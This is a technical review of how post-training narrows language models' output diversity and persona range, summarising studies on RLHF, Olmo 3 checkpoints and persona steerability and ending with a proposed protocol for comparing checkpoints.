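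The personas seem to share part of an internal scale for preferences but place tasks at different points on it. Two personas can use the same direction in the model's activations and want opposite things, so overlap between their representations doesn't mean that they behave alike.

The sharing is partial, since a correlation of 0.24 explains about 6% of the variance. It may also depend on the model and on how researchers create the persona. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, Gilg and colleagues found almost no transfer between the default assistant and a sadistic persona created by fine-tuning. They suggest that a smaller model may have to fit its personas' preferences into a common space, while a larger one can keep them more separate.

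## How much output diversity does post-training remove?

Most studies of how post-training affects variety don't test personas. They compare the unprompted outputs of a base model with those of its post-trained versions. In one family of open models with 7 billion parameters, post-training removed about two-thirds of the variety in meaning. In one branch of that family, nearly all the loss came before any preference training, although people often blame RLHF for such losses and there is a good theoretical reason to suspect it.

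### Why a reward favours a few answers

RLHF trains a model to earn a high average reward without moving too far from the checkpoint it started from, which is called the reference model. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it, and r(y) its reward. Training then maximises

average of r(y) − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's own answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and β sets its weight.

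To find the best π, we set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows, this gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The same form was known long before language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work on control theory in the 2000s.

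Suppose the reference model answers in the sergeant's voice half the time and in the musician's voice the other half, and the reward model scores the sergeant's answers 1 point higher. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the sergeant's odds by exp(2) ≈ 7.4, so the trained model uses his voice 88% of the time. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies his odds by exp(10) ≈ 22,000.

| β | Musician's share | Effective number of voices | Musician's share, reversed penalty |
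|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.79 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.44 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 1.00 | 5% |

If both voices received the same reward, their shares would stay at 50% for any β. The formula therefore predicts a loss of diversity only where the reward model scores one voice higher, but even a slight difference in scores is enough if β is small.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. A model that mixes the two voices always earns less reward on average than one that uses only the sergeant's, so without a penalty the best strategy is to drop the musician's voice altogether, however small the difference in reward.

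With the penalty, the musician never disappears completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every option some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. That conclusion is strictly true, but at β = 0.1 a user would need about 66,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the musician at least once.

The last column of the table comes from a different penalty, which averages log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) over the reference model's answers. This penalty grows when a model stops giving answers that the reference model gives. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the option with the highest reward still takes nearly all the probability if the reward gap is large enough relative to β. But with this penalty, the musician's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β as β falls, instead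 of exponentially, so at β = 0.1 he still gives one answer in 21.

### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether RLHF has this effect in practice. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF. Each checkpoint wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. If D is any measure of the diversity of a set of texts, they define

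per-input diversity = (1/N) × Σᵢ D(all 16 summaries of post i)

across-input diversity = D(one summary of each of the N posts)

A model that always wrote the same summary for a given post would have no per-input diversity. It could still have high across-input diversity, because the posts are about different things. Across-input diversity falls if the model uses the same stock phrases for every post.

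For D, Kirk and colleagues used the number of distinct word sequences, the average distance between embeddings, and a score from a natural language inference (NLI) classifier. The classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and more contradictions give a higher score.

On the first two measures, the RLHF model had much lower per-input diversity than the supervised one, but only slightly lower across-input diversity. The NLI measure showed no meaningful difference in either kind of diversity.

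The reward model can't fully explain the drop in across-input diversity. Kirk and colleagues also had the supervised model write 16 summaries and used the reward model to pick the best. The chosen summaries had about as much across-input diversity as the supervised model's ordinary output, or more, so the training method must matter too.

Kirk and colleagues found that a larger β reduced diversity, although according to the formula it should keep the model closer to the supervised checkpoint and preserve more diversity. The formula describes the best possible end point, which a real training run may not reach.

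The study also has two limits. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity between models trained to follow general instructions, though they suspect their measures work poorly on long answers. They compared RLHF only with supervised fine-tuning, so they couldn't tell how much diversity fine-tuning had already removed from the base model.

### Losses at each stage of training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed diversity from the base model onwards. They used 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and a checkpoint from every stage. All 13 have 7 billion parameters and descend from one base model:

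- *Think* models write out their reasoning before they answer. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning followed.
- *Instruct* models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but the supervised examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
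- *RL-Zero* models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. There are six of them, trained with different rewards or for different lengths of time.

Karouzos and colleagues tested the models on 15 tasks in summarisation, programming, reasoning, following instructions, storytelling and contested questions of value. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written-out reasoning. Then they measured lexical diversity (distinct word sequences), semantic diversity (average distance between embeddings), NLI diversity and the Vendi score.

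The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the diversity in the Think models, and the effects of the later stages roughly cancelled out. In the Instruct models, supervised fine-tuning removed 38%, preference training another 23% and reinforcement learning 5%. Both ended with about a third of their original diversity.

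The temperature probably makes these losses look slightly smaller than they are. The developers recommend a temperature of 1 for the base model, and its semantic diversity was 11% lower at 0.6 than at 1.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data influence when diversity disappears. In their explanation, a model that learns to imitate a narrow set of examples from two teacher models becomes narrow too, which leaves little diversity for preference training to remove. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct model began from the Think checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had 38% of the base model's diversity, and fine-tuning on the broader data raised this to 62%, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. Nobody knows what effect the same data would have had if training had started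 from the base model.

### Is RLHF to blame?

The Think models show that a checkpoint can lose most of its diversity without RLHF. The study can't show what RLHF would have done, because none of the Olmo models went through it in the usual form. Their preference training used direct preference optimization, and their reinforcement learning had no KL penalty and mainly rewarded answers that a program could check.

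Earlier studies disagreed about which post-training stage was responsible for the loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that attributed the loss to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning, to the reward step in creative tasks, and to direct preference optimization in storytelling. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training affect the variety of single tokens and of whole outputs differently. These findings could all be correct if the effect of each stage depends on how much diversity the previous one left.

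This would also reconcile the Olmo results with those of Kirk and colleagues. Their supervised model learned from the summaries included with about 120,000 Reddit posts, presumably by many writers, so it may have kept enough variety for RLHF to remove a lot.

The RL-Zero models retained 93% of output diversity, but this is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because the training changed most of them very little. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A language model judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's.

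*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced the number of different answers a model gave, even to problems it hadn't yet solved. The paper suggests that when a model learns to concentrate on one answer to the problems it can solve, its answers to the other problems also become less varied.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' written reasoning was making their answers less diverse. They suppressed the reasoning by giving the models an empty reasoning section, and report that diversity did not recover on any task. They conclude that the loss is in the model's weights and that users can't undo it by changing the format.

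The paper's own results for summarisation contradict this. Without reasoning, the final Think model's semantic diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and roughly doubled on two sets of news articles. Quality also fell. On Reddit posts, a judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary 13% of the time, down from 38%, so some of the recovered diversity may have come from bad summaries.

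### Different words with the same meaning

"The dog ate my homework" and "A hound devoured the assignment" share almost no words but mean nearly the same thing, so the pair has high lexical diversity and low semantic diversity. The two measures moved in opposite directions on many of the Olmo tasks.

The clearest case is storytelling, where the Think model's lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6, although the judge preferred its stories to the base model's 97% of the time. On the school maths problems, semantic diversity fell and so did lexical diversity, from 0.45 to 0.32.

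The lexical diversity measure pools the words of all 16 answers, so it can rise either because the answers differ more from one another or because each answer repeats itself less. Base models often repeat themselves in long texts, which may explain the very low starting value for stories.

The average Vendi score across all tasks fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Karouzos and colleagues describe these scores as effective numbers of modes, but 1.8 doesn't mean the model gave two distinct answers. Sixteen answers with the Think model's average similarity of 0.88 would score about 1.9 even if they formed no groups. The Vendi score also uses the same embeddings as the semantic measure, so it isn't independent evidence.

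The loss was among the largest on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, where both kinds of post-trained model kept only 22% of the base model's semantic diversity. The NLI score fell much less, from 1.09 for the base model to 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. A score above 1 means that the answers contradict one another more often than they agree. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflect a range of views or simple incoherence. They also caution that their measures can show that the set of answers has narrowed, but not which perspectives have disappeared.

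### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives

Some lost diversity is no loss at all. If a base model gives six wrong answers to a sum and a post-trained model gives none, its answers are less varied and more useful. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic diversity twice, once for all the answers and once for the correct ones only. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

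share = (fall in diversity among correct answers) / (fall in diversity among all answers)

The table applies this to the base model and the final Instruct model.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
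| Python programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |
| Python programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety came from wrong programs. On the other tasks, correct answers also became more alike. Karouzos and colleagues give similar shares for most tasks (83% for IFEval and 57–64% for mathematics), but their figure of 38% for MBPP doesn't fit the diversity scores they report.

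These shares are approximate because the base model's correct answers come mostly from easier problems, while the Instruct model also solves harder ones. If easier problems have fewer possible solutions, the comparison understates the narrowing.

In theory, rewarding correct answers need not make them less diverse. Suppose a base model solves a problem by one method 30% of the time and by another 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60%. If both methods earn the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. As β shrinks, the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero and the two methods approach 75% and 25%, keeping their original three-to-one ratio.

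*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that real training may miss this end point, because a network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to represent the base model's exact mixture with the errors removed. If it can't, training with a small β pushes it towards a few reliably correct answers. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

The Instruct model's last stage, reinforcement learning, shows a similar pattern on the school maths problems. It raised accuracy from 77% to 80%, but semantic diversity among correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074. This stage had no KL penalty, so nothing in its objective kept the model using each correct method as often as before.

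Overall diversity can rise even when correct answers become less varied. An RL-Zero model trained for longer on programming solved 66.5% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Its answers were slightly more varied overall than the base model's (0.44 against 0.41), but its correct programs were less varied (0.07 against 0.12).

Sampling 16 answers and taking the most common one can improve accuracy, but it helps less when a model's correct answers are less varied. On the school maths problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had little room to improve, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical, so the extra 15 added almost no information.

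### The length of the answers

Post-trained models often write longer answers, which can distort a comparison of diversity. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, propose a measure that takes length into account. Their canopy entropy is the total uncertainty about an answer before the model writes it:

canopy entropy = uncertainty about the length + uncertainty about the words, given the length

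Suppose a base model writes 20 tokens with 1 nat of uncertainty each, and a post-trained model writes 100 tokens with 0.3 nats each. If we ignore uncertainty about length, the totals are 20 and 30 nats, so the base model has effectively exp(20) possible answers and the post-trained model has exp(30). A per-token comparison would still rank the base model as more diverse, because each of its tokens is less predictable.

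Cheng and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models on sentence completion, mathematics, programming and storytelling. Fine-tuning generally reduced uncertainty, both per token and in total, but the size of the reduction varied a lot between tasks. In base models, longer answers tended to have less uncertainty per token, which suggests that they became repetitive. In fine-tuned models, longer answers more often matched or exceeded short ones in uncertainty per token.

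They also found that uncertainty per token predicted semantic diversity much better after fine-tuning. The correlation nearly tripled when they controlled for length, task, prompt and model family. They conclude that fine-tuned models turn uncertainty into differences in meaning more efficiently.

This complicates claims that rest on token probabilities, but it doesn't contradict the semantic losses in Olmo. A higher correlation means that the remaining uncertainty is more about meaning, but there could still be much less of it. Length is a problem for embeddings too, since an embedding compresses a long answer into the same number of values as a short one and may blur its details. Karouzos and colleagues rule out length as an explanation by comparing average lengths across tasks, but this doesn't show whether differences in length between checkpoints affected the results.

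### The same answers from different models

Each of these measures describes one checkpoint, but different models can also produce similar output. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which found highly uniform output in post-trained models across many families and sizes.

To detect this, researchers would have to pool the models' answers, as with personas, and compare the pool's effective number with each model's own. Measuring each model separately wouldn't reveal it.

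Shared training data could make models more alike. The Olmo models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT models, and other developers who train on outputs from the same models may end up with similar assistants. Adding a second company's model to a simulated population might therefore increase variety less than expected.

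## Does a loss of output diversity mean a loss of personas?

The Olmo 3 losses in output diversity were measured on prompts that assign no persona, so they don't show what happens when a prompt describes someone. A checkpoint might answer in a single voice by default and still play 20 distinct people when asked. Another might give varied answers, but with the same variation whichever persona it is assigned.

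The numbers in this table are invented. Each is an effective number of answers or personas, and any two answers are either identical or completely different.

| Checkpoint | Default diversity | Within-persona diversity | Between-persona diversity | All persona answers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One default voice, 20 on request | 3 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Varied, but unaffected by the persona | 60 | 60 | 1 | 60 |

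The first checkpoint has three stock answers in its default voice and three in each of 20 other personas. The second draws on the same 60 answers whatever the prompt. When the prompt doesn't assign a persona, the second looks 20 times as diverse as the first. When we pool the answers from all 20 personas, the two look equally diverse. Only the between-persona number shows that the second checkpoint has no personas.

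### More obedient and less varied

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, compared how closely models follow a persona with how diverse their statements are within it, and found that as one increases, the other can decrease. They built each persona from an opinion in American surveys, with or without a demographic label such as "political liberal". Seven models wrote 50 statements for each persona at a temperature of 1. GPT-4 then classified each statement by which of two opposing stances it supported. Steerability is the share of statements that supported the persona's assigned stance.

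Liu and colleagues measured diversity as the average embedding distance between statements from the same prompt, which is a measure of within-persona diversity. They included only statements that took the assigned side, so a model couldn't score higher by producing statements for the other side.

Six of the models come from Llama 2, with 7 or 70 billion parameters. The steerability figures below are calculated from the paper's scores and averaged over both sizes and three subjects (politics, race and gender).

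| Training | Steerability, stance only | Stance typical of the demographic | Stance unusual for it | Diversity, 7B | Diversity, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (Tulu 2) | 81% | 82% | 71% | 0.522 | 0.535 |
| Direct preference optimization (Tulu 2) | 88% | 87% | 77% | 0.431 | 0.478 |
| RLHF (Llama 2-Chat) | 90% | 90% | 80% | 0.353 | 0.415 |

Steerability rises down every column, and diversity falls. If a model is given two opposing stances equally often and takes the assigned side 81% of the time, the between-persona number is about 1.23 out of a possible 2. At 90%, it's about 1.45. On this narrow test, the RLHF models kept the two sides further apart than the supervised models did, but their statements within each side were more alike.

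The test is narrow because the prompt contains the stance. A model that restated that stance 50 times would have perfect steerability and no diversity. The demographic label had a much weaker effect. After removing phrases such as "as a political conservative", Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish statements written with a label from those written without one. It was right only 62% to 66% of the time on average, while guessing would presumably give 50%.

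The study has no base model, so it can't show what supervised fine-tuning had already changed. Llama 2-Chat was also trained on different data than the Tulu models, so its results may not be due to RLHF. The two Tulu rows make a cleaner comparison and show the same pattern with smaller drops in diversity, 17% for the smaller model and 11% for the larger one.

### Steering by example

A persona prompt can also include examples of what a person has said. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested whether models adjust to these examples. In many of their tasks, the model reads a description and several answers by one person, then predicts that person's next answer. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B.

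Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train assistants for. Instruction tuning was more likely to help than to hurt on eight ordinary test sets with right answers. The tuned models could still learn a task from examples, but they had more trouble adjusting to a particular person or source.

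Accuracy often fell only slightly. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its loss, the average of −log p for the answer the person gave, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability of the true answer fell from 22% to under 2%. The tuned model gave far too little probability to answers other than its top guess. A simulated population drawn from such a model would contain too few people with unusual answers.

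Because these scores average over different numbers of examples, they don't show whether the tuned models learned less from each example or started from a worse guess.

Sorensen and colleagues also counted how many different valid answers a model could produce. They used 22 tasks whose answers a program can check, and sampled 100 answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. The table gives the average number of distinct valid answers. The last column is for models trained with their method, Spectrum Tuning.

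| Prompt | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

The base models did worse than the tuned ones when given only a description, because fewer than 20% of their answers were valid. When given examples, they produced about twice as many distinct valid answers as the tuned models. If personas work the same way, an experiment that gives every checkpoint only a one-line description will underestimate the base model, and adding a few lines in the person's own words may reverse the ranking.

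Spectrum Tuning is a form of post-training, which shows that post-training need not narrow a model's outputs. It uses supervised fine-tuning on more than 40 sources of varied data, such as different people's answers to the same survey. Given several outputs from one source in random order, the model learns to predict each from those before it. When there is no single right answer, the best prediction spreads probability over all the plausible ones.

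Sorensen and colleagues normally start from a base model, but they also tried starting from the instruction-tuned models. After one pass through about 39,000 training sequences, these models produced 33.4, 42.0 and 45.2 distinct valid answers with the three kinds of prompt, nearly as many as those that started from base models. Either instruction tuning had left most of the range of answers in place, or the models relearned it quickly.

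### Continuing a real person's conversation

Kang and colleagues tested whether base models write more like real people than instruction-tuned models. They took conversations from five collections: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI assistants, and two sets of dialogues about tasks such as booking a restaurant. They cut each conversation off just before a person's turn and had a model write that turn eight times. They compared seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 24 billion parameters and reported full results for six.

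Three of their measures matter most here:

- The *Vendi score* here comes from embeddings of the eight continuations for each context.
- *Self-BLEU* measures how many short word sequences each continuation shares with the others written for the same context. A higher score means less variety.
- *MAUVE* compares a pool of model-written turns with a pool of human ones. It sorts their embeddings into clusters and checks whether both pools fill the same clusters to the same extent. A score of 1 means that they match.

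On Reddit, the scores changed as follows from the base model to the tuned one:

| Model | Vendi score | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 → 4.8 | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.97 → 0.69 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 6.2 → 5.1 | 0.02 → 0.08 | 0.97 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 → 4.4 | 0.01 → 0.17 | 0.96 → 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.4 → 4.1 | 0.01 → 0.20 | 0.97 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.5 → 3.5 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
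| Qwen3-14B | 6.3 → 3.3 | 0.01 → 0.31 | 0.96 → 0.78 |

Across the five collections, the tuned model had a lower Vendi score in all 30 comparisons, a higher Self-BLEU in 29, and a lower MAUVE in 28. The Vendi scores may understate the loss of diversity, because Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before computing them. If a model wrote the same reply seven times and an unrelated one once, it would score 2 after this step instead of about 1.5.

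This is strong evidence that tuned models produce less varied continuations of a conversation. It is weaker evidence about personas, because the test used no persona set. The earlier turns only partly reveal who is speaking, so the eight continuations can differ both in who the speaker seems to be and in what the same speaker might say. A tuned model could lose either kind of variety and get the same Vendi score.

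MAUVE compares turns from many speakers, but it ignores which turn belongs to which conversation. If a model swapped the sergeant's and the musician's replies, its score wouldn't change. A low MAUVE score therefore shows that the turns as a whole differ from human writing, but not whether the speakers have become more alike.

The prompts also differed. The base models continued a plain transcript, while the tuned models were instructed to write as the user, so some of the difference in results may come from the prompt rather than the training. The comparison is still fair for someone choosing a simulator, since each model gets the kind of prompt that suits it.

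More variety isn't always more realistic. Kang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. On Reddit, the base models' perplexity was 11 to 15 for the human replies and 16 to 23 for their own replies. The two would have been equal if the models' predictions had matched human writing exactly, so the base models may be more erratic than people. The study had only one human reply per context, so it can't show how much eight replies by the same person would have varied.

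One comparison of people, base models and tuned models used a travel-planning task in which the prompt listed the traveller's private preferences, such as outdoor seating. When the other speaker opened by asking how the traveller was, the real person and the base model both replied with a short pleasantry, while the tuned model said it wanted places with outdoor seating. Tuned models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 of the listed preferences per turn, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. Kang and colleagues think the tuned models' count was inflated because these models copied phrases from the list, whereas base models paraphrased them. Even so, a persona classifier would identify the travellers played by tuned models more easily than the real ones.

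### A base model that writes and a tuned model that selects

Base models sometimes go off topic or lose track of what a speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues propose a tandem model to correct this. The base model writes several candidate turns, and an instruction-tuned model picks one. In one version, the instruction-tuned model checks the candidates in order against a list of criteria and picks the first that meets them all. It must copy the chosen turn exactly, so it can't rewrite the turn in an assistant's voice.

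On Reddit, with the tuned Qwen3-14B as selector, the results depended mainly on which model wrote the candidates:

| Writer | Vendi score, alone | Vendi score, with selector | MAUVE, alone | MAUVE, with selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 6.3 | 5.6 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Selection reduced diversity slightly in each case, but much less than having the tuned model write. Its benefits varied. In a set of booking dialogues, the selector raised MAUVE from 0.67 to 0.87 when the Mistral base model wrote the candidates, but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.40 when the Qwen base model wrote them.

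The same arrangement could help with assigned personas, because the selector could reject lines that don't fit the description, but it can only choose from what the base model writes. If 5% of the base model's lines fit an unusual persona, eight candidates include a suitable one only 34% of the time, and it takes 45 candidates to reach 90%. A selector that looks for obvious signs of the persona could also favor lines that announce the persona's preferences, as in the travel-planning task.

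### The same personas in several checkpoints

The most direct way to address this question would be to give the same personas to a base model, its supervised fine-tuned version and its version trained with reinforcement learning, then compare how distinct the personas' answers are in each model. None of the studies discussed here does this.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, come close. They compared pairs of 7-billion-parameter models before and after preference training, using the same personas for both. In one task, each of 150 personas named the colour it associated with a word, twice per word, for 199 words. The diversity score for a word is the average over personas of

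|distance between the persona's own two colours − average distance between different personas' colours| / √2

Suppose the sergeant's two colours for "obligation" are 10 units apart, and colours from different personas are 30 units apart on average. He then contributes (30 − 10)/√2 ≈ 14. If his two colours were also 30 units apart, he would contribute nothing, because they would differ as much as colours from different personas do.

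People scored 15.8, higher than any model. Preference training lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, which is statistically reliable but small on this scale. In a second task, about which animals or politicians are most alike, preference training also reduced the estimated probability that the simulated people held more than one concept of the same thing.

Most of the models in the "before" group had already gone through instruction tuning. The exception was the base version of Llama 2, which Murthy and colleagues excluded from both tasks because it gave too many invalid answers. The study therefore shows a modest effect of preference training but provides no evidence about the effect of turning a base model into an assistant.

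It also found that putting a random Wikipedia sentence before the question increased diversity more than a persona description did. Some of the difference between personas may therefore reflect sensitivity to any change in the prompt, so persona experiments need a control.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) included base models, but it tested how well models predicted the behaviour of 208,021 participants in psychological experiments instead of testing generated answers. Instruction-tuned models predicted the participants' responses less well than base models did, though the average effect was small (d = 0.11). Greater certainty can't be the whole explanation, because the tuned models' best guesses were also less accurate.

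Adding details such as age, gender, nationality and education to the prompt made almost no difference for either base or post-trained models, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. This held even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. The result is evidence against the idea that base models use short descriptions well and lose that ability in post-training. But the transcripts also contain the participant's earlier responses, which may have been more informative than the added details.

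Binz and colleagues found that the gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew over four generations of Qwen, from d = 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Results from 2024 may therefore understate the effect of current post-training.

### Three readings of the evidence

We can interpret these findings in at least three ways. The invented numbers below show what each would predict for 20 personas with different labels, such as "nurse" or "sergeant".

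| Checkpoint | Default diversity | Within-persona diversity | Between-persona diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Post-training shrinks the range | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| It changes only the default | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| It improves obedience to labels but flattens the people | 6 | 1 | 20 |

Default diversity is the same in all three cases, so it can't tell them apart.

**Post-training shrinks the range of characters.** On this reading, the model can no longer play some characters, even with a fuller description or examples of the person's speech. The poorer predictions of individuals' answers and the drop in coverage after role-play fine-tuning both fit this view. The recovery after Spectrum Tuning is evidence against a permanent loss, but it came from further training, so it doesn't show that a better prompt would be enough.

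**Post-training may change only the default character.** If so, the other characters should be as distinct and varied as before when a prompt asks for them. Measurements of activations give this some support, since base and tuned models represent many roles along similar directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that directions for four traits form early in training and still work for steering after post-training. But Liu and colleagues found that diversity fell even though every prompt assigned a stance, which conflicts with the strict form of this hypothesis. The model could still keep the same number of characters while each becomes more repetitive.

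**Post-training makes models follow persona labels more closely but portray less varied people under each label.** This explanation fits the rise in steerability and fall in diversity that Liu and colleagues found, and the travellers who announce their preferences. It is also compatible with the poorer predictions of individuals, because following a label closely doesn't help to predict someone who is unlike the stereotype. It explains more of the results than the other two explanations, but the evidence on how closely models follow labels comes from models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

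Personas that share labels would test this third reading. Suppose the 20 descriptions cover five nurses, five sergeants, five musicians and five teachers, each with a different life story. A model that responds only to occupation would have a between-persona number of about 4, although it would look perfect in a test with one person per occupation. If post-training had changed only the default, the five nurses would still differ from one another as much as they did in the base model.

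## How should the persona ranges of two checkpoints be compared?

Having both checkpoints play five nurses with different life stories can help distinguish between the three accounts of post-training, but only if each checkpoint gets a fair chance to play them. The procedure below combines steps that mostly come from separate studies. Nobody has tested the combination, and the sizes are only suggestions.

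1. Choose 40 people, four from each of ten occupations, and use the same 40 for every checkpoint.
2. Write ten open questions that all 40 people could answer, such as what they would do with an unexpected day off.
3. Have each checkpoint answer every question five times as every persona, at the same temperature, and cut the answers to a similar length. This gives 2,000 texts per checkpoint.
4. Calculate the within-persona and between-persona numbers for each question, then average them over the ten questions.
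5. Train a persona classifier on a checkpoint's answers to five of the questions and test it on its answers to the other five.
6. If real people have answered the same questions, put their answers through steps 4 and 5 as well.
7. Ask the questions again after 10 and 20 turns of conversation, in copies of the saved dialogues, with the same user lines for both checkpoints.
8. Calculate an interval for the difference between the checkpoints.

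A temperature of 1 is the natural choice because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A second run at a lower temperature would show whether the ranking of the two checkpoints depends on this setting.

### Calculating the numbers and their uncertainty

The order-2 score is the safer choice here, since the order-1 Vendi score grows with the number of texts. Let S be the average squared similarity between two different answers by the same persona, and D the average squared similarity between answers by different personas. With m personas,

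within-persona number = 1/S

between-persona number = m × S / (S + (m − 1) × D)

This is the earlier order-2 formula with one adjustment, which is also part of the synthesis. It leaves out the pairing of each text with itself and reweights the remaining pairs, so the between-persona number is 1 if S and D are equal and m if D is zero. Here is an invented result for 40 personas:

| Checkpoint | S | D | Within-persona | Between-persona |
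|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.40 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.58 |
| Post-trained | 0.64 | 0.49 | 1.6 | 1.30 |

Both between-persona numbers are better compared with a human score than with 40, which makes them look tiny. If 40 real people scored 1.7 with the same embedding, the base model would be close to the human score. Calculating S for people requires two answers to the same question from each person, perhaps some weeks apart. Without the second answers, only D can be compared.

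Two groups of people never match exactly, so a comparison with human data needs a realistic ceiling on similarity. Kang and colleagues estimated one by randomly splitting a set of human booking dialogues in half 100 times and comparing the sequences of dialogue acts in each half, such as a request followed by thanks. For sequences of up to three turns, the two human halves resembled each other more than the models' dialogues resembled human ones.

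The bootstrap, the usual way to calculate an interval, works badly for diversity scores. It draws 40 personas from the 40 with replacement, so only about 25 of those drawn are different on average. The repeats count as extra personas with identical answers, which lowers the score. It is better to draw 20 different personas, use the same 20 for both checkpoints, recalculate the difference in scores (with m still set to 40), and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives a rough interval because, for a simple average, half-samples drawn this way vary about as much as the full estimate would vary from one set of 40 personas to another. Leaving out one question at a time would show whether a single question produces the whole difference.

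### Giving a base model a persona

An instruction such as "You are a nurse from Leeds" is a poor test of a base model because the model may continue it as a job advertisement or a scene from a novel. Sorensen and colleagues found that base models did far better with examples than with a description alone. Instead of an instruction, researchers can give the model a text that the person would plausibly continue.

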